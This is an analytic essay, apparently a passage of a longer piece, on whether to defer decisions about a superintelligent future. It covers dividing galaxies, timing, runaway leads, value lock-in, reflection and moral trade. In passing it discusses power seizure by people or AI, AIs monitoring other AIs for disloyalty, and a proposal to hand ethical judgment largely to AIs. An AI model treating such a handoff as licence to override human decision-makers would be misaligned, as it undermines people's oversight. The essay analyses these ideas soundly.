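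Critics disagree about whether the division would last. One commenter expects rich owners to use their property to take even more from everyone else. Alexander is more hopeful in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, where he argues that voters may lose patience with immortal, unemployed plutocrats and tax them until wealth evens out. *On owning galaxies* rejects the idea that property rights will survive superintelligence, and if they don't, the dispute is pointless. A commenter there replied that property rights might survive if AIs simply follow their companies' specifications, which wouldn't tell them to redistribute everyone's wealth.

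### Keeping the shares more equal

The essay's first remedy is to forbid people from selling their galaxies, leasing them for long periods or borrowing against them. Similarly, US law already prevents people from signing away their Social Security benefits. The supplement considers only a waiting period before people can sell, and calls even that somewhat paternalistic.

A ban on sales would block trades that benefit both sides, including the trade of the galaxy for the seaside house. It would also be hard to enforce. The essay suggests that people who stay on Earth could mine their galaxy and send the output home. But an owner could promise all of that output to somebody else, which would have the same effect as a sale. Someone would have to detect and refuse such contracts for billions of years. A nightwatchman could do it, but only with broader rules and more surveillance than Forethought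 wants.

The other remedy is to divide only part of the universe at first. The supplement considers distributing 10 per cent of resources now, another 10 per cent in a century, another in a millennium, and so on. The essay's version would start with everything within 1,000 light-years and move outward 1,000 light-years at a time, with a new competition or civic process for each zone. The second zone has seven times the volume of the first, and the third has nineteen times, so most resources would remain unclaimed for a long time. People could also correct mistakes between rounds.

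Very long waits would put resources out of reach. If each date in the supplement's schedule came ten times later than the one before, the ninth share would arrive after a billion years and the tenth after 10 billion. At the rate Ord estimates, about a fifth of the reachable resources would be gone by the ninth date and nearly all of them by the tenth. People could avoid much of this loss by sending probes early to hold the galaxies in trust.

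Later rounds would also give people a reason to multiply. If everyone received an equal share of the next round, a group of a million that doubled every year by copying itself would outnumber 10 billion other people within 14 years. The essay proposes counting all the copies as one person. That rule might not cover copies with small differences, or children whose parents had secretly shaped them to share the parents' aims. The winners of the first round could also use their resources to make themselves more capable and win the later ones. The essay acknowledges this and suggests that the rules could compensate for it, but doesn't say how.

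### What the AIs would decide

The plan relies on AI to work out what its universal rights mean. According to the supplement, a superintelligence might need to think hard to define torture and slavery precisely, because this requires an account of what makes an experience bad. One commenter asked why AIs that could answer such questions couldn't also settle the rest of ethics, given slightly more time. The delegates could then find out what an ideal civilization would look like before negotiating their treaty.

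One of the plan's authors largely agreed, replying that AIs might be able to solve nearly all these problems and that in practice "we should mostly be handing off to the AIs at this point". The team included the galaxies and auctions to show concretely what the solutions might look like.

This reply describes a much larger handoff than the one in 2040, because people would also rely on AIs to answer the deepest questions about value. That brings the plan closer to CEV. By the grades used for the other nine plans, the division of the galaxies is an outcome, but the author's advice names AI as a later decider.

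The plan therefore needs AIs that are good at philosophy. The commenter thought it seemed to assume that this ability would come automatically with superintelligence. The author conceded that it might be very difficult to achieve and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. For now, the team's answer is that many people would have years to work with human-level AIs and would, with luck, make progress. But during those same years, people would be debating what AIs should value while taking advice from AIs whose philosophical judgment nobody yet knew how to test.

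## Whether the decisions can wait and whether they can be undone

Plan A would settle some questions during a ten-year pause and leave the hardest ones to superintelligence. Putting off a decision does lasting harm only if events force the choice before good advice is available and nobody can reverse the result. The case for deferral therefore depends on how many important choices meet both conditions.

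### Choices that come before the help

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to fit about a century of technological progress into less than a decade. To show how that would affect decision-making, they imagine the years since 1925 happening ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought the United States would have taken a quite different and much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

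MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that a lot of work can wait. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, searching by hand for more candidate drugs today achieves little. Nanotechnology will probably also come late enough for AI to help manage it. They use their test to find exceptions, and the clearest is an attempt by people to seize power. The head of a government or an AI company could try this with systems well short of superintelligence. If it worked, the same people would control the superintelligence that came later, and nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power. They expect this danger to arise before the danger of AI seizing power for itself, because a takeover is easier for AIs that are helping people who already have some power.

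The best chance to prepare for some other, later challenges comes early. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and those norms could affect how large a drone army a country feels free to build later. Precedents can last a long time. The last significant treaty on outer space, for example, has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

Institutions also take time to change, and AI may not speed them up much. If superintelligence arrives in the second year of a president's four-year term, that president will make the decisions, whatever voters have learned since the election. Replacing a chief executive or negotiating a treaty can also take months or years, so people who want responsible leaders in place have to start well in advance.

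Agreements to share power are also easiest to reach before anyone knows who will win the race to superintelligence. If value rises with the square root of resources, for example, a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's resources is worth about 45 per cent as much as having all of them, while a 20 per cent chance of having them all is worth only 20 per cent as much. The United States and China could therefore both gain by promising now that whichever of them builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits.

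The last part of the test is about who gets AI advice, and when. In 2025, civil servants in Britain and the United States who worked on sensitive matters couldn't easily use the most powerful models available to the public. If that continues, the leaders of AI companies could have superintelligent advisers while the officials who regulate those companies don't. Governments could change their security and purchasing rules now, and train staff to use the tools before a crisis.

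All five cases mainly concern who will hold power, and none requires anyone to decide now what a superintelligence should ultimately aim for. MacAskill and Moorhouse want companies to settle some questions of value early, such as what an AI should do when a president's order may violate the constitution, but that is also largely a question about power. Their test therefore supports the narrower form of deferral, in which people postpone deciding what superintelligence is for but not who may command it.

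### When waiting is worth the risk

A decision that people put off may never reach them, because someone else may make it first. The risk is worth taking if the better decision they expect to make later outweighs the chance of losing it. Let *p* be the chance that somebody pre-empts them, and measure the quality of each outcome as a percentage of the best achievable. Waiting is better when

(1 − *p*) × quality of the later decision + *p* × quality if pre-empted > quality of a decision now

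Suppose a decision now would secure 50 per cent of the achievable value, a later one would secure 80 per cent, and a dictator who took power before the later decision would leave 10 per cent. If the chance of a dictator is 20 per cent, the expected value of waiting is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 10 = 66 per cent, so people should wait. If the chance is 50 per cent, the expected value of waiting is only 45 per cent, and they should decide now. The two options are equal when the chance of a dictator is 30 ÷ 70, or about 43 per cent.

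That threshold depends on how much the advice helps. If it would raise the quality of the decision only from 50 to 55, people should wait only if the chance of pre-emption is below 11 per cent. Whether someone favors waiting will therefore depend on how wise they expect AI advisers to be and how likely they think dictators are.

A third option is to agree on a temporary rule that keeps the question open. Suppose such a rule would cut the chance of pre-emption from 50 to 20 per cent but lose 2 points of value. Waiting under the rule is then worth 64, compared with 50 for deciding now and 45 for waiting without it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a rule of this kind for space, an agreement that nobody will send settlers' probes beyond the solar system for the time being. This would leave open who should own the stars.

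The inequality assumes that a decision made now is final. If people can revise and improve it later, they lose much less by acting early.

### How a small lead grows

The chance of pre-emption depends partly on whether one group gets far ahead of the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a toy example to show how this could happen even if nobody cheats. They describe the size of an economy at time *t* as

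E(*t*) = exp(*t*ⁿ)

When *n* is 1, this is ordinary exponential growth, with a constant growth rate. When *n* is greater than 1, the growth rate itself keeps rising, as it might if AI sped up the research that improves AI. Now suppose two groups follow the same curve, but one is a distance *c* ahead. The leader's economy is larger than the follower's by a factor of

exp((*t* + *c*)ⁿ − *t*ⁿ)

With *n* = 2 and *c* = 1, this simplifies to exp(2*t* + 1).

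| Time | Leader's advantage, ordinary growth (*n* = 1) | Leader's advantage, accelerating growth (*n* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 20 times |
| 2 | 2.7 times | about 150 times |
| 3 | 2.7 times | about 1,100 times |

The leader only started earlier, and its policies are no better than the follower's. At time 0 the two might still negotiate as rough equals, but by time 2 the follower has little to bargain with.

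The example leaves out several things that could narrow the gap. The follower might copy or steal the leader's technology, and accelerating growth has to stop somewhere. If both economies reach the same ceiling, the follower eventually catches up, unless the leader has prevented it in the meantime. The leader could do this by claiming resources in space, because the Sun gives off around a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. States have turned temporary advantages into lasting ones before. Russia expanded its territory about fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and it is still powerful largely because of that land.

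### How values could last a million years

Nobody has managed to make a society's values permanent. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted 12 years. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) argues that this record is a poor guide to what will be possible after AGI. Regimes have ended because foreign armies invaded, leaders died, new technology favored different values, or supporters rebelled, and AGI could remove each of these causes. The paper argues that human-level AI would be enough to make very long-lasting institutions feasible, but it doesn't claim that anyone will build them.

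The first step is to store the values. Writing preserves only a little of what the writer thought, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology creates. An institution could instead store a whole AI mind that had spent years discussing its founders' goals with them. When a hard case came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of that mind and ask for its judgment. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

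The second step is to protect the stored mind from damage. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of each piece of data and goes by the majority. If each copy has a chance *p* of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two copies fail or all three do:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

If each of three copies has a 1 per cent chance of error, the majority is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. That is too often for a very long-lived institution, which could expect about 300 failures if it checked and repaired its copies once a year for a million years. But the risk falls very quickly as copies are added. With 21 copies, the chance of even one failure in a million years is about 3 in 100 billion. Real systems use more efficient codes than simple repetition. Keeping the copies far apart also protects them from anything short of a worldwide disaster.

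The institution then needs loyal staff. Human officials have their own wishes, but if the institution has solved the alignment problem, it could fill every essential post with AIs that share its goals. It could test them in simulated crises, reset them often to a trusted state, and have other AIs watch them for signs of disloyalty. A rich enough society could even afford to watch every human constantly. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year. If computing became six times cheaper each decade, which is at the slow end of past trends, the cost would fall to about $2,400 by 2042. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would be enough, because the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a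 rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

Finally, outsiders must be unable to overthrow the institution. The argument assumes that the institution starts with unchallenged military and economic power worldwide, perhaps because most of the great powers set it up together. After that, the main outside threat would be an alien civilization, which might not appear for billions of years.

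A whole society could also lock in its values by agreement. If two countries programmed their armies to enforce a treaty and checked each other's code, the treaty might continue even if both countries came to regret it. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect technology that lets people shape preferences directly. A religious believer could remove their own capacity for doubt and design their children to share the faith. If rulers designed most new minds, a dictatorship might need no secret police, because its citizens would sincerely support it. Even a society without a dictator could lose an important source of moral progress if each generation designed the next to agree with it.

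MacAskill's own estimate is fairly moderate. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the present uncertainty (measured as variance) about how good the future will be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is a guess, but it doesn't depend on anyone building a government that lasts a million years. If star systems turn out to be easy to defend, the way they are first divided up could last almost that long.

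### Why lock-in might fail

Finnveden and colleagues are confident that an institution could store its values and survive natural disasters. They are less sure that its AIs would keep the same values, and acknowledge that they can't rule out every source of drift. An AI has to keep learning to act well, and what it learns may change what it cares about. Human values seem to be many habits and intuitions mixed in with everything else a person knows, and an AI's values may be similar.

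Perfect storage can't prevent this, because the world can change even if a rule stays the same. If a constitution gives every citizen one vote, for example, the stored judges would have to decide whether copies of a digital citizen can vote, and either answer would give the rule a meaning its founders never considered. The institution could brief several judges in different orders and compare their verdicts, but they might disagree on a question like this, as the three people deciding the fate of Mars did.

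Majority voting doesn't help if all the judges make the same mistake, for example because one persuasive argument misleads every copy. If the chance of such an error is 0.1 per cent a year, the values have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years and almost no chance of surviving 10,000, no matter how many copies there are. To give them the same 37 per cent chance over a million years, the institution would have to keep the risk to one in a million a year.

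An institution that was frightened enough could reduce the risk of drift by forbidding the arguments that might cause it. It could end research in philosophy, and even halt technological progress to prevent new dilemmas. Bad or incoherent values might then survive because nobody was free to examine them. The possibility of drift is therefore a weak source of comfort, since the regimes most willing to forbid inquiry would also be the best at preventing drift.

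In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of *What We Owe the Future* on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson argues more broadly that immortality alone doesn't make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software can be copied forever and still "rots", the programmers' term for an old program that stops working well. But cities change largely because new people replace the old, and software mostly fails because the systems around it change. A regime with loyal AI staff and no rivals could prevent much of both kinds of change. Hanson's stronger point is that one power would first have to take over the world, and he doubts that any AI project will leap far enough ahead to do it.

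If no single power takes over, competition continues, and that might be no better for human values. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, an online essay, optimistically assumes that the first powerful AIs are fairly kind, defenses contain dangerous outbreaks, and everyone agrees to protect the Earth. In its scenario, most biological humans still die out 10 to 80 years later, because digital minds can copy and modify themselves, and whichever kinds seize the most resources become the most common. A lineage that starts as one mind in a million and doubles relative to the others every year would match their combined number within 20 years, and its descendants might care only about growth.

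This would also be irreversible, though nobody would have chosen it. The essay proposes a permanent safeguard powerful enough to stop such lineages, which must be in place before the minds that care about anything else lose their majority. Its author admits to being very uncertain. One commenter replied that someone who saw the first industrial steam engines in 1712 couldn't have foreseen the consequences, and that trying to plan that far ahead is likely to make the challenge harder. Either way, avoiding a world government isn't enough to keep all options open, because people might lose some of them to competition.

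### Lock-in through everyday advice

Researchers can't test million-year lock-in by experiment, but two recent studies model a smaller kind, in which AI assistants keep people attached to old opinions. In the first, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), each simulated person has an assistant that learns and influences their values, while the norms that would serve people best keep changing.

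The person follows those norms at a distance, which settles at

lag = (*v* ÷ *w*) × (1 + *α* ÷ *λ*)

Here *v* is how fast the best norms move, *w* is how fast people learn from the world, *α* is how strongly the assistant pulls people toward its picture of their values, and *λ* is how fast it updates that picture. In the model's standard settings, *α* and *λ* are both 0.1, and the assistant doubles the lag. If *α* rises to 0.5, people lag six times as far behind as they would without the assistant. Raising *λ* to 0.5 as well brings the lag back to double, so a strong influence does much less harm if the assistant updates its picture of people's values quickly.

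Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden, extreme change in norms. People whose assistants had little influence on them recovered quickly, while those whose assistants had a strong influence stayed badly adapted and kept using them heavily. They had no reason to stop, because each person and their assistant still agreed.

The study calls this value lock-in, but its equations describe a long delay. If the norms stop changing, people always catch up eventually, provided they learn from the world at all. The simulation ran for 120 steps after the change. With the standard learning settings, the equations imply that 6 per cent of the original gap would remain at that point if *α* were 0.1, and 37 per cent if it were 0.5, but both gaps would still be closing. A delay can do permanent harm only if something irreversible happens during it. The model also treats adapting to new norms as beneficial,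 although someone who lived through the rise of fascism would have done better to lag behind. The study acknowledges that resisting social change can be a moral duty.

In the second study, the mistake really is permanent. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, imagine people who each gather evidence about some fact and also consult the same AI, which learns from what they believe. People treat the AI's answer as new evidence, although it partly repeats their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence and repeats it to everyone. The group becomes certain of something false when

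(number of people) × (AI's trust in people) × (people's trust in AI) > 1

In a group of 100 people, if both kinds of trust are 0.09, the group finds the truth (the result is 0.81), but if both are 0.11, it settles permanently on a false answer (the result is 1.21). This threshold is low, but trust may fall as groups grow, since a poll of millions can influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends. People also check facts, and AI can learn from sources other than human opinion. Qiu and colleagues leave open how much these effects would counteract the loop.

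In one simulation, 100 agents run by a small language model repeatedly consulted an AI authority that summarized the group's own views. On one question, about the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the agents began in two camps and held nearly the same opinion after 200 rounds. In real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models, the variety of ideas in people's messages fell suddenly after some new versions came out and stayed lower, though in some cases it increased over time. These results are evidence that AI can narrow what people talk about, but much weaker evidence that people couldn't change their minds again.

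Both studies matter for deferral because they concern the AI advisers people would be waiting for. If AI makes people more certain of what they already believe, a decision made after ten years of AI advice may be no better than one made today. That would lower the quality of the later decision in the timing inequality and weaken the reason to wait.

### Keeping choices reversible

Some early decisions are unavoidable, so several proposals aim to make them easier to undo. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and global institutions expire after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution and law to lapse after 19 years, because he thought the Earth belonged to the living. Intelsat also began under temporary agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and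 these took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join a US-led project.

Twenty years may be far too long if AI speeds everything up. Forethought suggests a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation has been done, so it would end sooner if progress accelerated.

Expiry dates work better for grants of power than for limits on it. A council whose authority lapses has to ask for it again, but if a ban on secret loyalties in military AI has an expiry date, anyone who wants a private army needs only to block the renewal. A sensible treaty would let its institutions expire but keep its protections until members agree on replacements. An institution that controls the only superintelligence might still ignore its expiry date, so outsiders or other members need some means of enforcing it.

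The case for delay is clearest in space, where a small first move could decide a great deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that in under a minute the Sun gives off enough energy to send 10 billion one-kilogram probes toward other galaxies at 99 per cent of the speed of light. Building the equipment to capture that energy would take much longer, but once it existed, there might be no time to negotiate. Governments could agree now that nobody may claim resources beyond the solar system without international approval, and divide those resources later, perhaps in the stages that critics of Plan A suggested.

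Such rules might pass easily while they still seem like science fiction. A country with no plans to leave the solar system gives up nothing by promising not to leave alone. Governments could also set a limit that takes effect only once an intelligence explosion begins, or once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. But it is hard to interest diplomats in a subject that seems so remote, and American policy already gives companies wide freedom to extract resources in space. A ban on claims would also eventually need an enforcer, though enforcement could start with inspectors who watch launches rather than a monitor on every probe.

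The broadest measure is to slow the intelligence explosion, which would delay many of these choices at once. Governments could require safety tests for any AI that helps develop other AI, keep people involved in each step of the research, or stop companies from pooling their chips. Forethought estimates that pooling would quickly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs. Leaders have a selfish reason to agree, because they could easily lose office if the economy doubled every six months.

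One way to slow down is for the leading country to build a large lead and then use it to proceed cautiously. This is risky because, as the growth example shows, a lead big enough to make a pause safe may also be big enough to let the leader dominate everyone else. Nobody could force the leader to pause, either. Forethought therefore prefers a lead held by a coalition of democracies, by several companies within one country, or by a fully global project.

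Rival countries could instead slow down together. If they had to choose only once, each would be tempted to race ahead while the other waited, but when they choose repeatedly, each can respond to cheating by speeding up too. This works only if a country discovers the cheating before it falls too far behind to respond. Countries can watch each other build power stations and chip factories, and could agree to limit how many they build each year. A better algorithm running on existing chips would be much harder to detect, and the fastest part of the intelligence explosion may come from algorithms alone.

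## Whether those in power would reflect, and whether reflection would bring agreement

Keeping a choice open helps only if the people who will make it then think about it, and if thinking improves their decision. Deferral, the long reflection and CEV all rely on both conditions. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) asks whether people with power would come to agree on what makes the future good and then act on it. It concludes that this is unlikely, and that trade between people with different values is a better hope.

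Whether people in power would reflect on what is best depends a lot on why they want to do good. Suppose Alice gives money to the poor because she thinks it is the best thing she can do. If she learned that something else was better, she might switch, or she might carry on because helping the poor is what she cares about. She has much reason to spend years working out what is best only if she would switch. A surprising number of people who read drafts of Forethought's essay thought that, under the right conditions, even a global dictator would discover what is valuable, come to want it, and mostly achieve it.

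### Why the powerful might be generous

Most people want things for themselves and also have some wish to do good. Selfish wants usually fill up quickly, so a rich enough person might spend nearly everything on other people. Suppose someone with wealth *W* spends *c* on themselves and gives the rest away, and their satisfaction is

ln(*c*) + (*W* − *c*) ÷ *k*

An extra dollar spent on themselves adds 1 ÷ *c*, which shrinks as they spend more, while every dollar given away adds 1 ÷ *k*. They therefore spend on themselves until *c* reaches *k* and give away the rest. If *k* is $10 million, someone with $10 million gives nothing, someone with $20 million gives half, and someone with $10 billion gives 99.9 per cent. A weaker wish to do good means a larger *k*, but whatever *k* is, someone rich enough would give away most of their money. Forethought expects the people who make society's decisions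 after AGI to be millions or billions of times richer than people are now.

Patience could also favor generous people. Those who care about future generations tend to save more, so their share of the world's wealth should grow. If their wealth grew by 3 per cent a year and everyone else's by 2 per cent, theirs would increase about 130-fold relative to everyone else's over 500 years. Over 30 years, though, the relative gain would be only about a third, so this helps little if people make the main decisions soon. Patient people can also be selfish or badly mistaken.

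Arel suggests that competition may be hiding good intentions at AI companies. Each company's leaders may believe they have to win the race to benefit the public, and could return to that aim once they have aligned AI. Members of the public seem open to reflection too. *Aligned with who* describes a 2023 survey in which Beth Barnes, Marius Hobbhahn and a coauthor asked 1,000 Americans which values developers should put into smarter-than-human assistants, government advisers and robots. They concluded that people may be open to AI that follows "reflection procedures", or processes for coming up with better values, and that the usual way of choosing an AI's values would produce the result people liked least. But people can endorse reflection in a survey without giving anything up, and few of those 1,000 people will decide which values AI gets.

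### Why they might not reflect

Today's richest people don't behave as the formula predicts. Forethought puts the total wealth of billionaires at around $16 trillion. At a real return of 5 per cent, they could give away $800 billion a year without becoming poorer, but they give about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that. This is weak evidence against the idea that wealth alone makes people generous, because some of them may plan to give much more later.

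Selfish wants may also never be fully satisfied. Someone might want to own galaxies as collector's items, or to build ever more shrines to themselves. Very rich people would spend most of their resources on whichever of their wants is slowest to be satisfied, and that want might not be a kind one.

Abundance can't satisfy the desire for status, because one person can rise in a ranking only if another falls. The researcher David Althaus agrees that competition for status could become more common as scarcity recedes. He is less sure that the bitter politics of the United States, a very rich country, are an example. The country is also highly unequal and has a weaker safety net than most other liberal democracies, so people may be fighting because they feel insecure.

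MacAskill wants a viatopia to cultivate people's motivation to reflect, but many people may start with little. Forethought points out that politicians choose advisers who broadly share their worldview, and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is wrong. Ordinary people might refuse a superintelligence's advice too. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection they would spend the money on strangers, and still buy the present. Even a patient explanation might not persuade them, just as it would not have made a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC understand why online privacy matters.

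Some people would oppose reflection on principle. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* identifies two motives that lead people to deliberately resist change: malevolence and ideological fanaticism. Fanatical ideologies forbid criticism and treat doubters as evil. People with either motive may also see harm to others as good, which makes them more dangerous than people who are merely selfish or confused. A conqueror who only wants power could in principle still reconsider or accept a deal.

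*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people that tried to measure one such attitude. It counted people who said that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish evil people, that their unbearable pain should last forever, and that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves it. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 per cent gave all three answers, as did 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Wei Dai suspected careless answers because the results were so extreme, and he still thought the Chinese data less reliable after the researchers had removed suspect answers. The samples were also small, averaging at most about 180 people per country. But even if most of these answers were careless, the wish would still be more common than in the CEV example, where 1 per cent of people wanted to create a hell. The survey can't show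 whether these people would change their minds if they thought about it longer.

### Believers who ask AI to keep them faithful

People might also use AI to prevent themselves from reflecting. In the 2026 discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, Dai asked what would stop people from telling an obedient AI to "keep me faithful to X", partly to show their community how loyal they were.

Another participant expected this to be rare, because it seemed to need an odd combination of religious orthodoxy, strategic thinking about superintelligence and a wish never to change. The participant thought such people would probably control only a small share of the universe, and that over a billion years even they would find ways to create something beautiful. The participant also suggested a worldwide rule against permanent commitments by people who don't understand what they are giving up. Someone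 had argued earlier that dogmatic settlers were unlikely to keep their dogma for more than a couple of thousand years.

Dai replied that nobody has to think strategically. As soon as AI can do the job well, at least one of the world's billions of believers will ask for it, and others will copy them so as not to seem less devout. Dai compared this to the threat of hell for non-believers, an older way of enforcing faith. A third participant agreed and expected AI to lock in many people's values by default, especially in communities that teach their members to avoid any situation where they might question their faith.

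AI could also make isolation much easier. Parents who want to keep their children away from outside ideas now have to find suitable books, teachers and friends, and the children may later struggle to get work. AI could write the books, teach the lessons and monitor every conversation, and with a citizen's dividend nobody would need a job. If medicine greatly extended life, the same elders could run the community for centuries.

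There is already some demand for religious AI. According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), a group of universities found that chatbots often leave religion out of their advice when people need it most. The chatbots also subtly steer people who ask about conversion toward some faiths and away from others. Believers therefore have a fair reason to want their own AI. *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests* describes religious companies building "harnesses" for chatbots.

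People can want advice from their own tradition and still be willing to doubt it. *In God We Trust In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) points out that religious life often involves careful moral thought. Believers routinely consult clergy, scripture and their own consciences, which may make them more willing than other people to ask AI for moral advice. Forethought expects some people to allow only reflection that can't overturn a belief they start with, and that belief may be secular, such as environmentalism or a special concern for biological humans.

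Dai has the better argument about how the practice would start, since that would take only one believer and some imitators. It is much less clear how far it would spread. The proposed rule is also hard to put into practice, because an AI would have to explain the alternatives to someone whose aim is to avoid considering them. Adults may have a right to bind themselves, but parents could use the same AI on children who never made that choice. A right to leave also helps people very little if they never learn that there is anywhere else to go.

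### Why reflection might not bring agreement

Even people who want to reflect might reach very different conclusions. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* gives some reasons to expect them to agree. Human brains are very similar, and people's morals have converged a lot even though modern life is very different from the conditions in which humans evolved. People's selfish wishes also tend to concern their own lives rather than how matter is arranged across the universe.

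Forethought thinks today's agreement is a poor guide to whether people would agree if they had much more power. People agree about health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfying preferences matters both want to cure diseases. With much more power, the first might turn lives into undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy, which the second would regard as a terrible loss.

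People also conform because dissent can bring punishment. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until it came under intense pressure from the US government. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and small differences between their views could grow as they reflect more. Similarly, two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions will be close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles.

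The history of moral progress is only slightly more encouraging. Attitudes to slavery, women and democracy have improved across much of the world, but people today judge the past by modern values, so they would see progress whatever values they had ended up with. Some of the improvement also came because people who suffered injustice protested and organized. Chickens can't do that, and humans slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Designers could also create digital minds that never complain.

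Forethought's main argument is that agreement is unlikely whether or not moral truths exist. If they exist, they may seem alien to most people. If learning a moral truth would change what people want, some will avoid learning it, as people avoid lectures about giving to charity. If it wouldn't, everyone could accept it and carry on as before, like people who believe they ought to give to charity but don't.

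If there are no moral truths, people's conclusions depend on where they start and how they choose to reflect, as they did for Ana, Ben and Chloe on Mars. Even two utilitarians who wanted to create as much happiness as possible would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. Forethought compares reaching such agreement without moral facts to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack.

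This argument assumes that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best possible one. If almost any free, peaceful and prosperous world is close to ideal, reaching one requires much less agreement, and today's shared values may be nearly enough.

AI could help people reason, but Dai doubts that this would settle much. Every argument has counterarguments, which have counterarguments of their own, so the number of possible lines of thought grows exponentially. Philosophers who have read the same work on a problem still reach different conclusions. AI could explore many more of these lines than people can, but it might choose them badly or produce more than anyone could read. But Dai also notes that philosophy doesn't have to wait for experiments, so AI might speed it up more than it speeds up science.

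One person told Dai that today's Claude already has better philosophical reasoning and starting values than the US president, Elon Musk or the general public, so people should hand philosophy over to AI. Dai answered that AIs might give different people different answers, and wondered what Musk's model, Grok, tells him about philosophy. If each leader consults an AI trained to suit them, more reflection could make them disagree more.

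### What happens when people deliberate

Experiments show that ordinary people's political views can move closer together in the right conditions. In 2019, the political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues ran a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of the public studies balanced briefings, questions experts and talks in small groups. More than 500 American voters met in Texas for a long weekend. Among Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the country legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Democrats' support for some of their own side's expensive proposals also fell.

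In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether AI could help people reach agreement. Their system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how fair discussion can produce agreement. Small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on political questions, and the AI drafted a statement that it predicted the whole group would support. Members criticized the draft and the AI revised it. More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their groups were less divided afterwards.

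In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project came closer to the question of what AI should value when they asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The resulting constitution shared roughly half its ideas with the one Anthropic had written. The organizers left out proposals that divided the participants, so the document records what people already agreed on and doesn't show whether they could have settled the rest. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports that Anthropic has also asked religious thinkers for help. In an encyclical, Pope Leo XIV argues against imposing the power of algorithms from above, and according to the article, Anthropic's experiment suggests how hard this may be in practice.

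These results apply to superintelligence only to a limited extent. People share a great deal of background on immigration and the rules for a chatbot, and learning the facts can settle part of those disputes. Neither is true of whether to fill distant galaxies with digital minds. The experiments lasted hours or days, so they covered only the start of the much longer reflection at issue here. The participants had also agreed to take part and had no power to lose by changing their minds. The results are more encouraging for the practical agreements that people need early on, such as a rule that no one person may command a superintelligence.

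### Trading instead of agreeing

People may not have to agree on values if they can trade. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) argues that groups competing for power can often expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. In a simple moral trade, if Annie cares most about recycling and Bob about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie no longer littering, and both will think the world has improved.

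On a larger scale, suppose two groups divide 1,000 galaxies, one of which is the Milky Way. The homebodies want comfortable lives near Earth. They don't care about other galaxies, and each extra piece of the Milky Way matters less to them than the last. The expanders want to create as many good lives as possible and value every galaxy equally. As a percentage of the best each group could get, their scores are

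homebodies = 100 × √(share of the Milky Way)

expanders = number of galaxies ÷ 10

| Situation | Homebodies | Expanders |
|---|---|---|
| They fight for everything, with even odds | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| Each owns half of every galaxy, no trade | 71 | 50 |
| Each owns half, then they trade | 100 | 99.9 |
| Homebodies own 1% of every galaxy, no trade | 10 | 99 |
| Homebodies own 1%, generous trade | 100 | 99.9 |
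| Homebodies own 1%, hard bargain | 14 | 99.998 |
| Homebodies own nothing | 0 | 100 |

In the third row, the expanders give up their half of the Milky Way and receive the homebodies' half of the other 999 galaxies. Both groups get almost everything they want without either persuading the other. Superintelligence could also make contracts that nobody can break, so neither group would have to trust the other.

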